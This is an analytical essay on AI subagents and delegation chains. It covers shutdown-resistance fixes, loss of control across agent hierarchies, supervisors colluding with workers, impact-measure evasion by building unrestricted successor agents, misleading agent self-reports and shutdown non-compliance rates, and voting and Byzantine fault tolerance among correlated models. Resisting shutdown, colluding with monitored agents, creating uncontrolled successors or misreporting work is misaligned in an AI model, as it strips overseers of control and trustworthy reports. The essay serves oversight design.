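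Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between being shut down earlier and later, which is different from being indifferent. Someone who cannot say whether she would rather be a doctor or a musician usually still cannot say after the orchestra adds 100 euros to its offer, whereas someone exactly indifferent would take the extra money. A lack of preference can therefore survive the small benefits that defeat utility indifference. But it does not by itself give a subagent a reason to leave the switch alone when blocking it has no downside. If blocking does have a downside, the subagent can reject it because it leaves things slightly worse no matter when shutdown comes.

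Thorstad points out that some natural replies to Thornley reject the assumption that the agent does not care about tampering. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat the disgusting things he picks up on walks, but he drops them when asked. A subagent might likewise want to finish its task unless someone tells it to stop. Developers would still have to train the subagent to have that conditional preference and to keep it when the task is very important.

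Another approach ranks goals instead of removing a preference. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can make an agent meet five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class. It instead proposes several separate rewards in strict order. The agent compares actions by the safety rewards first, including those that concern shutdown, and uses the task reward only to choose between actions that the safety rewards leave tied. With a single reward, a penalty of 50 for ignoring the switch fails as soon as the task is worth 51, but under the strict ranking no task reward is large enough to override the safety rewards.

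Strict ranking also has problems. If every action carries some tiny risk of interfering with the switch, the subagent must choose the least risky one, however little it achieves, unless the designers set a level of risk that it can ignore. The ranking protects the switch from a badly specified task, but the designers still have to specify the safety rewards correctly. An error in the top-ranked reward is worse than an error in an ordinary one because no lower-ranked reward can compensate for it.

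These approaches can be combined. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for all three elements in its title. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lesser good makes up for a loss of a greater one. The paper also requires a machine's preferences about its task to be independent of its preferences about shutdown.

Thorstad objects that designing models to accept shutdown imposes a high "safety tax" by making them perform worse, and he doubts that the arguments for resistance justify this loss. Many goals would suffer badly in a catastrophe, so an agent that cared at all about people might have good reason to accept shutdown if its actions were about to cause one. But it would have to recognise the danger, and an overconfident agent may not. How much performance is worth giving up also depends on how often subagents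 would otherwise resist. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven current models usually stopped when told to, with failure rates between 0.8% and 3.6% depending on the setting, but that none complied in every scenario.

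## Subagents that create subagents

A subagent that stops when the health authority tells it to may already have handed part of its work to other agents, which carry on. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the early example of AutoGPT, a rudimentary agent that could create other agents to help with a task. Each agent in the chain is a subagent of the agent above it and a principal to the agent below. The authority can set rewards, limits and a stop command for the agent it deals with directly (the parent), but whether these also apply to the agents the parent creates depends largely on the parent.

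### How much of an instruction survives

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967), each level of a firm carries out only a fraction r of what the level above intended. After k levels, the fraction left is r to the power k. If each of four levels carries out 90%, the result is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

and a third of the original intention is lost, although no single level did badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to chains of AI agents. If each agent loses 3% of the principal's intent, a chain of five loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. The 3% is an assumption, not a measurement.

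Williamson wanted to explain why firms do not grow forever. In the simplest version of his model, which Mookherjee (2009) sets out in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a manager can oversee only a fixed number of people, so a growing firm has to add levels. As an invented example, suppose each manager oversees five people, wages double with each step up, and a worker costs 30% of what he would produce under perfect control. The most profitable firm then has seven levels, counting the owner, if r = 0.9, and fourteen if r = 0.95.

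If software agents each cost 1% of what an agent would produce under perfect control, the same calculation makes the most profitable chain 42 levels long, with about 1.3% of the work at the bottom being what the principal wanted. The chain can be this long because the model treats lost control only as lost output. A principal whose subagents might do damage with the other 98.7% should use far fewer levels.

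The formula also gives too low a figure when levels correct one another's errors. If a reviewer with the original instruction restores half of what each level loses, r rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and four levels keep 81% instead of 66%. If the last agent can read the original instruction, changes made by the levels in between may not matter much.

An extra level can improve the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents required to use subagents with agents forbidden to use them, in 1,200 runs with six models. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files covered from 86.9% to 97.3%, though the agents' reports on incomplete reviews remained misleading. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from delegating. When a task involved knowledge that the delegating model lacked, delegation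 could make accuracy much worse, while the same model did much better if it used the search tools directly. So r can be above or below 1, depending on the task and on how well the agents exchange information.

The average share of requirements that survive can also hide the loss of a critical one. Suppose an instruction contains ten requirements, and each has a 90% chance of surviving each level, independently of the others. After four levels, 66% of the requirements survive on average. But if one of them is to keep the vaccine cold, that requirement is lost about a third of the time, and the authority loses the whole shipment. The chance that all ten requirements survive is only about 1.5%.

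A created agent often cannot tell what information is missing from its task. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tests an arrangement in which a parent may forward a task unchanged, split it up, reword it or leave out sensitive context. The created agent sees only what the parent forwards, not the original task or the parent's reasoning. If the parent leaves out the reason for a request, the created agent lacks the information it would need to refuse.

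### Whether supervision must weaken with depth

Williamson assumed the loss at each level and did not explain it. He pointed to psychology experiments in which information lost content as people passed it along a line, even though each person was satisfied that they had kept everything important. When economists tried to derive the loss from incentives, they found that it did not have to build up from level to level.

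Mookherjee describes a 1978 model by Calvo and Wellisz in which supervisors check people at random and dock the pay of anyone they catch idling. Suppose an owner can keep ten people working 80% of the time this way. If she hires ten supervisors instead and checks them equally often, they will also work 80% of the time, so the firm gives each of them eight people to check instead of ten. Everyone at every level still works 80% of the time, and the firm can add levels without limit as long as the original one-level firm was profitable enough.

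This depends on people not knowing when a check is coming. If they know, they work only while someone is watching, and the owner's time again limits the size of the firm. A principal has the same problem if its subagents can recognise tests.

In a later model by Qian, the firm's output is multiplied by the effort of every supervisor in the chain, so the losses build up again. Mookherjee objects that nothing in the model explains why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its influence on the people below. With subagents, one possible reason is that a parent passes down the instruction as well as checking the work. If it garbles the instruction, the agents below may work perfectly on the wrong task. Random checks can keep a long chain working, but the authority also needs a way to get its original instruction to the agents at the bottom.

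### A supervisor who sides with the supervised

Calvo and Wellisz assumed that supervisors report honestly. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, asked what happens if the supervisor and the worker can make a secret deal. In his model, the worker knows whether the job is easy or hard and the principal doesn't. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of which it is, and can hide that proof but cannot forge it.

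Suppose a delivery agent knows whether each route is easy. To stop it from passing off easy routes as hard ones, the authority has to let it keep an extra 60 euros on every easy route. An honest supervisor who proves that a route is easy saves the authority that 60 euros. But if the supervisor can be bribed, the delivery agent would pay almost 60 euros to have the proof hidden, so the authority has to offer the supervisor at least 60 euros to show it and saves nothing.

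The authority can recover the money by paying the supervisor a lower fixed wage. If half of the routes are easy and the supervisor finds proof for half of those, it earns the reward on one route in four, or 15 euros per route on average. The authority can cut the fixed wage by that amount and break even. This works if the supervisor cares only about its average income, but a supervisor that dislikes risk will want compensation for the uncertainty. Tirole's principal therefore also weakens the worker's incentives so that there is less to gain from a deal. As a result, the worker puts in less effort.

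If a supervising subagent values no resource that others could give it, nobody can bribe it, but the authority can't reward it for honesty either. A supervisor that shares the worker's goal error may approve the worker's mistakes without a bribe. For example, if both are copies of a model that leans towards large orders, the supervisor may approve large orders because they look right to it.

An earlier version of the paper, Tirole (1985), also covers a supervisor that is free to write its own contract with the worker. In one example, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, and the principal sees only that the goods arrived. If the principal pays less when the engineer reports faults, the engineer and the worker can agree to report none and share the money. The reports are then worthless, so the principal would not hire the engineer. The principal can do better if it sees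 some result that depends on quality, such as how many doses spoil, or if it controls the terms between the supervisor and the worker. An authority that lets its purchasing agent hire other agents should therefore insist on seeing the terms.

Tirole observes that the favours are usually non-monetary. Workers may avoid making trouble for a lenient foreman, and defence contractors hire the officials they used to deal with. Such exchanges need a long relationship, so he suggests rotating supervisors and using outside auditors. The authority could go further and start a fresh copy of the supervisor for every job. The copy would have no memory of earlier favours, but it would have the same biases as the original. Tirole also expects organisations to rely on fixed rules, because a supervisor with no discretion has no favours to offer. But a foreman bound by such rules cannot excuse a worker even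 when he knows there is a good reason to.

### Limits that created agents do not inherit

Collusion requires two agents with something to gain, but a principal can also lose control when a parent agent builds a subagent without the parent's restrictions. Soares and colleagues (2015), whom Demski and Garrabrant cite on correctable successors, required that people still be able to correct or shut down a system after it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

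A subagent that accepts correction will not necessarily create subagents that can be corrected. If it is exactly indifferent to whether anyone presses its stop button, it has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to spend even one euro on giving the agents it creates a working button.

A subagent that defers because it is uncertain, as in the off-switch game, may also fail to pass its uncertainty on to the agents it creates. The vaccine subagent asks the pharmacist because it is unsure about the new supplier. If it then tells another agent to "arrange delivery from the new supplier", the instruction doesn't mention that doubt, so the second agent may see no reason to ask about the supplier.

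Limits on a subagent's effects can fail in a similar way. An impact measure penalises an agent for changing the world too much, and some versions penalise changes in the agent's own power to achieve various goals. Stuart Armstrong has described how an agent can get around these versions by building a second agent that pursues the same task without the penalty. As long as the first agent's own power stays roughly the same, for instance because the second agent restrains it, the measure registers little impact, whatever the second agent does.

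The designers could make the penalty also cover any agents the subagent creates, but they would have to define what counts as one. A copy of the same program clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a short script, a service the subagent rents, or a person it has persuaded to help should.

*Robust Delegation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses another restricted design, the quantilizer, which avoids optimising too hard. The designers supply a range of actions they trust on the whole, such as orders experienced clerks have placed. The quantilizer ranks these by its imperfect measure of value and picks at random from the top fraction f. If the measure overvalues the trusted actions by at most c on average, it overvalues the quantilizer's choice by at most c/f on average. With c = 2, that limit is 20 when f = 10% and 200 when f = 1%, so a designer who lowers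 f to get better results has to accept more risk.

MIRI points out that a quantilizer that builds other agents has no special reason to make them quantilizers too. If clerks sometimes commission software, then "commission a purchasing agent" could be among the trusted actions, and the new agent might maximise the flawed measure. The limit of c/f would still hold if c included everything such agents might do, but designers who estimated c from ordinary orders would have left that out.

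### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

Even a parent that wants to build only safe agents faces the problem of Vingean reflection, because it has to trust a successor whose exact actions it cannot predict. People trust their later selves in the same way. Someone driving to a new city plans the route in advance but leaves each turn of the wheel to be decided on the road.

Mathematicians have studied the strictest case, an agent that acts only on proof. Suppose a purchasing agent buys a batch of vaccine only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the purchase is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The natural argument for trusting the successor is:

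1. The successor will buy a batch only if T proves that the purchase is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every purchase the successor makes will be safe.

The agent cannot use step 2. That step requires T to prove □P → P for every statement P, where □P means "T proves P". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □P → P, then T also proves P. So if T could prove its own reliability in general, it would prove every statement, including "this contaminated batch is safe".

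The theorem follows from a self-referring sentence:

- Logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P".
- If T proves L, it can also prove that it does so, and combining the two gives a proof of P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
- If T also proves □P → P, it follows that T proves □L → P.
- But that is just what L says, so T proves L.
- T can then prove □L as well, and from □L → P it gets P.

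So the agent can prove □P → P only where it can already prove P. It would have to check each of the successor's purchases itself, so delegation would save it very little work. The axioms may be sound, but the agent cannot use them to prove it.

One way to let an agent trust its successor is to give the successor weaker axioms. An agent that reasons with a set of axioms T plus the assumption "T is reliable" can trust a successor that reasons with T alone. But each generation has weaker axioms than its parent, so a parent with five layers of such assumptions can justify only five generations. Another proposal replaces proof with probability, so that an agent can be highly confident in its successor's conclusions without claiming certainty. A third has the agent accept any option above some threshold rather than seeking the best one.

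An agent that simply assumes its successor is trustworthy risks putting off a task forever, which MIRI calls the procrastination paradox. For example, the agent might delay placing an order because it trusts its future self to place it, and the next day it would have the same reason to wait.

Paul Christiano has proposed that, instead of building a more capable successor, an agent could divide a problem among many copies of itself, arranged in a large tree. The agent would then need to trust only copies of itself. MIRI replies that the agent must still know how to divide the problem without creating harmful processes, such as a brute-force search that uses all the copies to exploit a flawed measure of success.

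Language models do not prove their actions safe before they act, so Löb's theorem does not directly limit them. They can test a new agent and accept some risk, as people do. But a parent that judges the new agent by its own standards will tend to miss faults that those standards don't cover. If the authority relies on the parent's approval, it needs some evidence about the new agent that does not come from the parent.

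### Subagents that want something only as a means

Arguably, despite these difficulties, created agents should often be easier to manage than their parent, because a parent usually creates an agent to achieve something that is only a means to the parent's own goal.

Suppose an agent's task is to find refrigerated vans, and it wants them only so that clinics receive their vaccine. It then has reason to leave other agents the money they need for syringes, to avoid damaging the road the vans will use, and to keep its bookings where the other agents can find them. If the authority decides to send the vaccine by train, the agent has no reason to resist cancellation, though it would have one if it wanted vans for their own sake.

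The argument extends beyond a single team because many different tasks need the same things, such as money, storage space and accurate records. An agent that avoided making these scarcer for others would be manageable for many possible principals, whatever their goals. The most ambitious version of the argument is that an AI system might be trained to have only goals of this kind and no final goal.

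The argument gives a parent a good reason to create agents that treat their tasks as means to an end, but it doesn't show that the parent will succeed. Demski and Garrabrant describe the opposite case, in which an agent that wants to save the world creates another agent that only wants to make money. The second agent may propose plans that look purely profitable but would destroy the world, because it has the instruction without the purpose behind it. An agent told only to "find twelve vans" also lacks the purpose behind its task, so a parent that wants a manageable subagent should tell it what the vans are for.

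A shared purpose also protects only those it includes. An agent that wants vans only so that this authority's clinics get their vaccine could still take vans from a neighbouring region. And if the parent has a goal error, its subagents may cooperate smoothly with it and with one another in pursuing the wrong goal. The parent would be able to manage them, but the authority might find all of them harder to stop.

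### Narrower permissions and traceable authority

Permissions can limit what created agents do, whatever their goals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends "authority attenuation", meaning an agent may pass on no broader permissions than its own. If the authority's subagent may spend 100,000 euros on vaccine supplies this month, an agent it creates might get 5,000 euros for transport until Friday. Even if agents further down the chain make errors, they should then stay within what the authority originally allowed.

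Limiting each subagent to its parent's budget caps the damage only if the limit applies to their combined spending. Otherwise, a subagent with a budget of 100,000 euros could create five agents and give each of them 100,000, and together they could spend 500,000. The payment system therefore has to deduct what each agent spends from one shared budget. Even a shared budget doesn't ensure that agents spend the money as the authority intended. An agent with 5,000 euros for transport can still hire vans without refrigeration.

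Permissions that expire help with shutdown. A stop command fails if it never reaches an agent, or if nobody knows that the agent exists. But an agent whose permission lasts two hours loses access within two hours anyway, unless someone renews it. The authority has to enforce the time limit outside the agents, for instance at the bank or in the supplier's ordering system, because a parent might fail to pass on an expiry date. Short permissions interrupt legitimate work, so a two-day delivery would need frequent renewals or a longer limit.

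A delegator can renew or withdraw authority sensibly only if it knows which agents received it. Each order can carry a record of every agent in the chain that authorised it, so that the delegator can find where a requirement was dropped. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) proposes a formal way to divide responsibility for errors among the agents in such a chain. Its method also learns how much authority to transfer in each context instead of following rules written in advance.

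A record is of little use if agents can write whatever they like in it. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) warns that current protocols for passing work between agents let agents report their own quality scores. An agent that wants more work has a reason to exaggerate, and choosing agents by such scores can give worse results than ignoring the scores. The paper proposes identities verified by a third party and explicit contracts for delegated work. Verification would also help the authority find out whether a parent chose the best agent for a job or just the one that reported the highest score.

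Some decisions may be too important to pass down the chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives guidelines for when people should keep control, according to *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*. The DeepMind paper draws on agency theory, the economics of transaction costs and research on how many subordinates a manager can oversee. A permission system can enforce a decision to keep control by withholding the relevant power from the first subagent, so that no agent below it can inherit that power.

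All of these controls are easiest inside one organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes systems governed by one organisation, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The health authority can cancel the permissions of every agent on its own servers. If one of those agents hires a courier company's agent, the authority can act only through whatever agreement it has with the company. On the open internet, there may be no agreement.

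### Who answers for a sub-delegate

Courts dealt with chains of delegation long before AI. Kolt explains that, under the common law, an agent generally may not appoint a subagent, with two main exceptions. An agent may do so if it reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency, if it cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. An agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

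The health authority could adopt much of this as a default. Its subagents would need permission to create other agents, except in defined emergencies, such as a refrigerator failing at night. A software agent that misjudges risks could treat too many problems as emergencies, so the authority could limit the exception to a short list of situations and require the agent to report each use.

The rule about responsibility is harder to apply to AI systems. Under the American restatement of agency law that Kolt cites, an agent has to be a legal person, such as an individual, a company or a government body. A human agent who appoints a careless assistant can compensate the principal, but an AI system owns nothing and the principal cannot sue it. So if a purchasing agent hires a bad courier agent, some person or organisation has to bear the loss, perhaps the authority, the developer or the courier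 company. A record of the chain can show which agent made the mistake, but the law or a contract has to determine who pays. Even the test for consent is hard to apply, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and there is no settled way to establish what an AI system believes.

Kolt raises further questions that existing law does not fully answer. One is whether an AI agent should be allowed to appoint people. He cites a test in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA. A permission system that covers only software would miss such delegation. Another is whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human principal. If it reports only to its parent, the parent can filter what the principal hears, much as Tirole's supervisor can hide evidence. But if every agent reports directly to the principal, the principal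 has to read all the reports, which is part of the work they wanted to delegate.

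## Using several subagents to check one another

The health authority could have subagents check one another's reports instead of reading them all itself, or give several subagents the same task and compare the results. Neither method requires the authority to know why a subagent fails, but both work only to the extent that the subagents fail on different occasions.

### Averaging several answers

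Suppose n subagents each estimate how many doses a region needs, and the authority orders the average. As in the earlier vaccine orders, each estimate has a lean b and a random error with variance s². Let ρ be the correlation between the random errors of any two subagents. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the average combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

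(ns² + n(n − 1)ρs²)/n² = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The lean is the same in every estimate, so averaging does not change it, and

expected loss = b² + s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If orders are measured in thousands of doses, with b = 0.2 and s = 0.3, one subagent has an expected loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Using nine subagents reduces the loss to 0.05 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.09 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, no number of subagents can bring the loss below 0.085. Averaging doesn't remove a goal error that all the subagents share, so 0.04 of the loss remains in every case. If the subagents have different leans, b is the average lean, and leans in opposite directions cancel.

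In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested averaging on questions whose answers can only be estimated. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models and measured each error in powers of ten. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single copy. If the copies' errors had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

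On any one question, the copies' errors were independent, as the theory of averaging requires. But all copies of a model shared a lean that changed from question to question, and this lean accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. Its variance corresponds to v in the purchasing example, where the lean depends on the request. Averaging n runs of one subagent leaves an expected loss of b² + v + s²/n, so adding runs shrinks only the last term.

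Discussion didn't remove the shared error either. The copies first answered alone, then saw one another's answers and revised their own in two further rounds. Their final answers were 93% less spread out, but the shared error was about as large as before, so a principal should not treat agreement after discussion as evidence that the answer is right. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič also used questions with known answers to correct each model, which removed its overall bias but not its errors on particular questions.

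These were small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and they had to guess the answers. A subagent that reads its figures from a stock table may make more errors of the kind that averaging removes.

### Voting

If the decision is whether to buy from a new supplier, the authority can take a majority vote. Three independent subagents, each right 80% of the time, produce a correct majority with probability

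0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Nine such subagents would be right 98% of the time. This illustrates a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If each is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows. For example, if each of three subagents is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 35% of the time. Adding voters therefore makes a wrong result more likely on a question that misleads most subagents.

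*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models correlated voting. With probability ρ, all the agents succeed or fail together, and otherwise they err independently. If each agent is wrong with probability ε, the majority's error rate approaches ρε as the number of agents grows. With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, three agents are right 84.8% of the time and nine are right 89% of the time, which is slightly worse than three independent agents. Adding more agents can't raise accuracy above 90%.

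How the votes are combined also matters. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) considers nine workers in three teams, where each team votes and its leader reports the verdict to a final vote. If each worker errs independently 20% of the time, the paper's formulas give an error rate of 3.0%, compared with 2.0% for a single vote of all nine. The team verdicts are less accurate because they omit how close each vote was. For example, if two teams choose the wrong answer by two votes to one and the third unanimously chooses the right answer, the wrong answer wins even though five of the nine workers were right. The leaders can avoid this by reporting the number of votes on each side.

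Voting can work even when most agents are wrong, provided their wrong answers differ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that on problems with many possible wrong answers, the right answer may still be the most common one. But language models often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

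### Requiring one approval or two

A principal can also have subagents check a proposal before it goes ahead. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organisations they called hierarchies, where every checker must approve a proposal, with those they called polyarchies, where one approval is enough.

Suppose each of two independent checkers approves 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. If the authority requires both approvals, it accepts 0.8² = 64% of the good proposals and 0.3² = 9% of the bad ones. If it requires only one, it accepts 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the good ones and 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the bad ones.

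Which rule is better depends on how many proposals are good. As in the off-switch example, let a good purchase be worth 10 and a bad one −20, with 0 for a rejected proposal. The average gain per proposal is then:

| Share of proposals that are good | One checker | Both must approve | Either may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 5.6 | 7.6 |

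At 70%, the choice of rule hardly matters. If the authority suspects that a subagent has started proposing many bad purchases, it should require both approvals, whether the cause is a goal error or a rationality error. If a subagent's proposals are nearly always good, the second approval mostly blocks purchases that the authority wants.

Correlated errors weaken the double check. If the two checkers share the same verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, requiring both to approve lets through 19.5% of bad proposals, compared with 9% if they always judged independently.

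The two rules also differ in how much harm a faulty checker can do. One checker might approve everything, either because its goals favor the purchases or because, like some reviewers in AI teams, it approves without checking. Every proposal then passes if one approval is enough, but if the authority requires both, it still has the other checker's judgment. A checker that rejects everything blocks every proposal when both approvals are required and does much less harm when one is enough.

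Requiring approval from two of three checkers is a compromise that prevents any single checker from passing or blocking everything. Three sound checkers would pass 89.6% of good proposals and 21.6% of bad ones. If one checker approves everything, a proposal needs only one approval from the other two, so 96% of good proposals and 51% of bad ones would pass. If one rejects everything, a proposal needs both of the others, and the rates fall to 64% and 9%.

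### Agents that may do anything

The calculations so far use an error rate for each subagent, which the authority may not know. Computer scientists have methods that need only a limit on how many agents are faulty. A faulty agent is called "Byzantine" if it may do anything at all, including telling different agents different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors.

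Three agents cannot reliably coordinate if even one of them is a traitor. Suppose a purchasing agent tells two couriers whether to set out. Courier 1 hears "go" from the purchasing agent, but courier 2 reports having heard "stop". Either courier 2 is lying or the purchasing agent gave them different orders. Courier 1 should go if courier 2 is lying, and because it cannot tell the two cases apart, it has to go in both. By the same reasoning, an honest courier 2 that hears "stop" from the purchasing agent has to stop. So if the purchasing agent is the traitor and gives them different orders, the two honest couriers do opposite things.

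A third courier solves this problem. Each courier tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one courier lies, each honest courier still has two true copies out of three. If the purchasing agent lies, all three couriers have the same three messages, so they reach the same decision.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 agents to withstand f faulty ones, which may behave arbitrarily. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, that agents can detect a missing message, and that each agent can send messages directly to every other. If agents can sign messages with unforgeable signatures, the group can withstand any number of faulty agents, because a sender can no longer misreport what another agent told it.

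The number 3f + 1 applies when the agents must agree among themselves. If the authority collects the answers itself, it needs only 2f + 1 agents, because f + 1 honest agents that give the same answer outvote f faulty ones.

Any such limit is useful only if the authority has reason to believe that at most f agents will be faulty. Suppose each of four subagents has a 5% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, two or more will be faulty only 1.4% of the time. But if the four are copies of one model and share any hidden fault, all four will be faulty 5% of the time, so the authority would be no safer than with one subagent.

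The honest agents in these theorems follow a fixed procedure, which language models do not automatically do. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. No agent was faulty or had a reason to prefer any particular number, but only 41.6% of the groups reached a valid agreement. The larger of the two models succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller 15.8%. The larger model's success rate was 75.4% when the instructions did not mention that some agents might be malicious, and 59.1% when they did. Most of the failed groups ran out of time rather than settling on a bad number.

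The authority can fix much of this by taking the calculation away from the models. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used a filter that discards the f highest and f lowest proposals before each agent sees the rest. Suppose four subagents propose 980, 1,010, 1,020 and 5,000 doses. The average is about 2,000, but without the highest and lowest proposals it is 1,015. With the filter, groups containing 15 honest agents agreed nearly every time, even when there were more malicious agents than the theorem allows. Anand and Pappas attribute this to their malicious agents proposing extreme values, which the filter removes. An agent that kept its proposals within the honest range could evade the filter.

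Both experiments used small models, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often the leading models of late 2026 fail. The filter's benefit depends less on the model, because ordinary code does the filtering.

### Agents with interests of their own

Counting every selfish agent as Byzantine is wasteful, and it fails if all the agents are somewhat selfish, because more than the allowed third would then count as Byzantine. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) therefore divides agents into three types. Byzantine agents may do anything, altruistic agents follow the agreed procedure even when it disadvantages them, and rational agents depart from it only if they gain.

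Their system let people store backup copies of one another's files. It guarantees that the service keeps working if at most (n − 2)/3 of the n agents are Byzantine, even if all the others are rational and none is altruistic. It does this by giving agents an incentive to behave honestly. An agent that promises to store a file and later returns the wrong data has signed two messages that together prove its fault, so the others can punish it. If an agent stays silent, its fault is harder to prove, because nobody else can tell whether it or its accuser is lying. The others therefore refuse to serve it until it sends the message they expect.

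The guarantee holds only if the designer knows what the rational agents want and those agents benefit from taking part in the long run. Aiyer and colleagues count agents that collude or pursue an unknown goal as Byzantine. A principal that does not know what its subagents want might therefore have to count all of them as Byzantine, which would exceed the limit on Byzantine agents and break the guarantee. Each subagent whose goals the principal learns leaves room under that limit for another it does not understand.

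The economist Kfir Eliaz treated this as a mechanism design problem. In his theory of fault-tolerant implementation, the principal knows that at most k players are faulty, but not which ones or what they will do. The principal looks for rules under which each non-faulty player does best by following its assigned strategy, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do. Such rules can guarantee the outcome the principal wants if, among other conditions, the faulty players are a minority and the players know one another's preferences.

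This is a strong requirement, and sometimes no rules can meet it. Suppose a subagent has to spend effort sending its data to a colleague that may be broken. Sending the data is worth the effort only if the colleague works, so no single choice is best in both cases. Aiyer and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that rational agents plan for the worst case, in which as many agents as possible are Byzantine and harm the rational agents as much as they can.

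Ittai Abraham, Joseph Halpern and their co-authors also allowed for collusion. They call an equilibrium (k,t)-robust if no coalition of up to k players can gain by departing from it, and if up to t unpredictable players cannot make the others worse off. Suppose a trusted mediator could produce such an equilibrium by collecting everyone's information and telling each player what to do. If there are more than 3(k + t) players, they can get the same result by exchanging messages among themselves, without knowing one another's goals. To allow for two colluding subagents and one unpredictable one, the authority would need at least ten subagents. With no collusion, k is zero and the requirement is again 3t + 1. The authority can use this method to replace a trusted mediator, but it still has to find a plan that would have worked with one.

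### Work with no single right answer

All these methods are easiest to use when honest agents should give the same answer. Four subagents that read the same stock table should report the same number, so a different number suggests a fault. But if the authority asks them to plan a vaccination campaign, they may write four different plans, all good. There is then no majority, and a harmful plan does not stand out by being different.

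Agreement also doesn't make a plan good. Lamport and colleagues wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define one. They argued that if the generals vote, a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option could be called bad. This argument assumes that the loyal generals judge well. If ten honest subagents all misunderstand how to store a vaccine, they can follow the procedure perfectly and still agree on a plan that spoils it.

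Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, handles the lack of a majority by adding evaluator agents that score the written answers. The system then combines the scores in a way that limits the influence of malicious evaluators. The usual methods apply because scores are numbers, but the result is only as good as the evaluators' judgment. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also has agents judge the messages they receive and filter out unreliable ones, but it covers only tasks whose answers can be checked objectively. Anand and Pappas leave agreement on plans to future work.

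A principal can make some open-ended work easier to check by dividing it into steps. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs for medical AI systems. One gives each agent a medical specialty and combines their opinions, while the other gives each agent a step in a standard procedure. The second makes errors easier to trace and rules easier to enforce, because the work follows a predictable path. The authority could check in the same way that a campaign plan covers every clinic and stays within budget. Whether the plan will persuade reluctant parents is still a matter of judgment, and the authority may have only other language models to consult about it.

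### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

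Studies of AI judges often convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between them. The average error of that many independent judges would vary as much as the actual panel's. For example, nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges.

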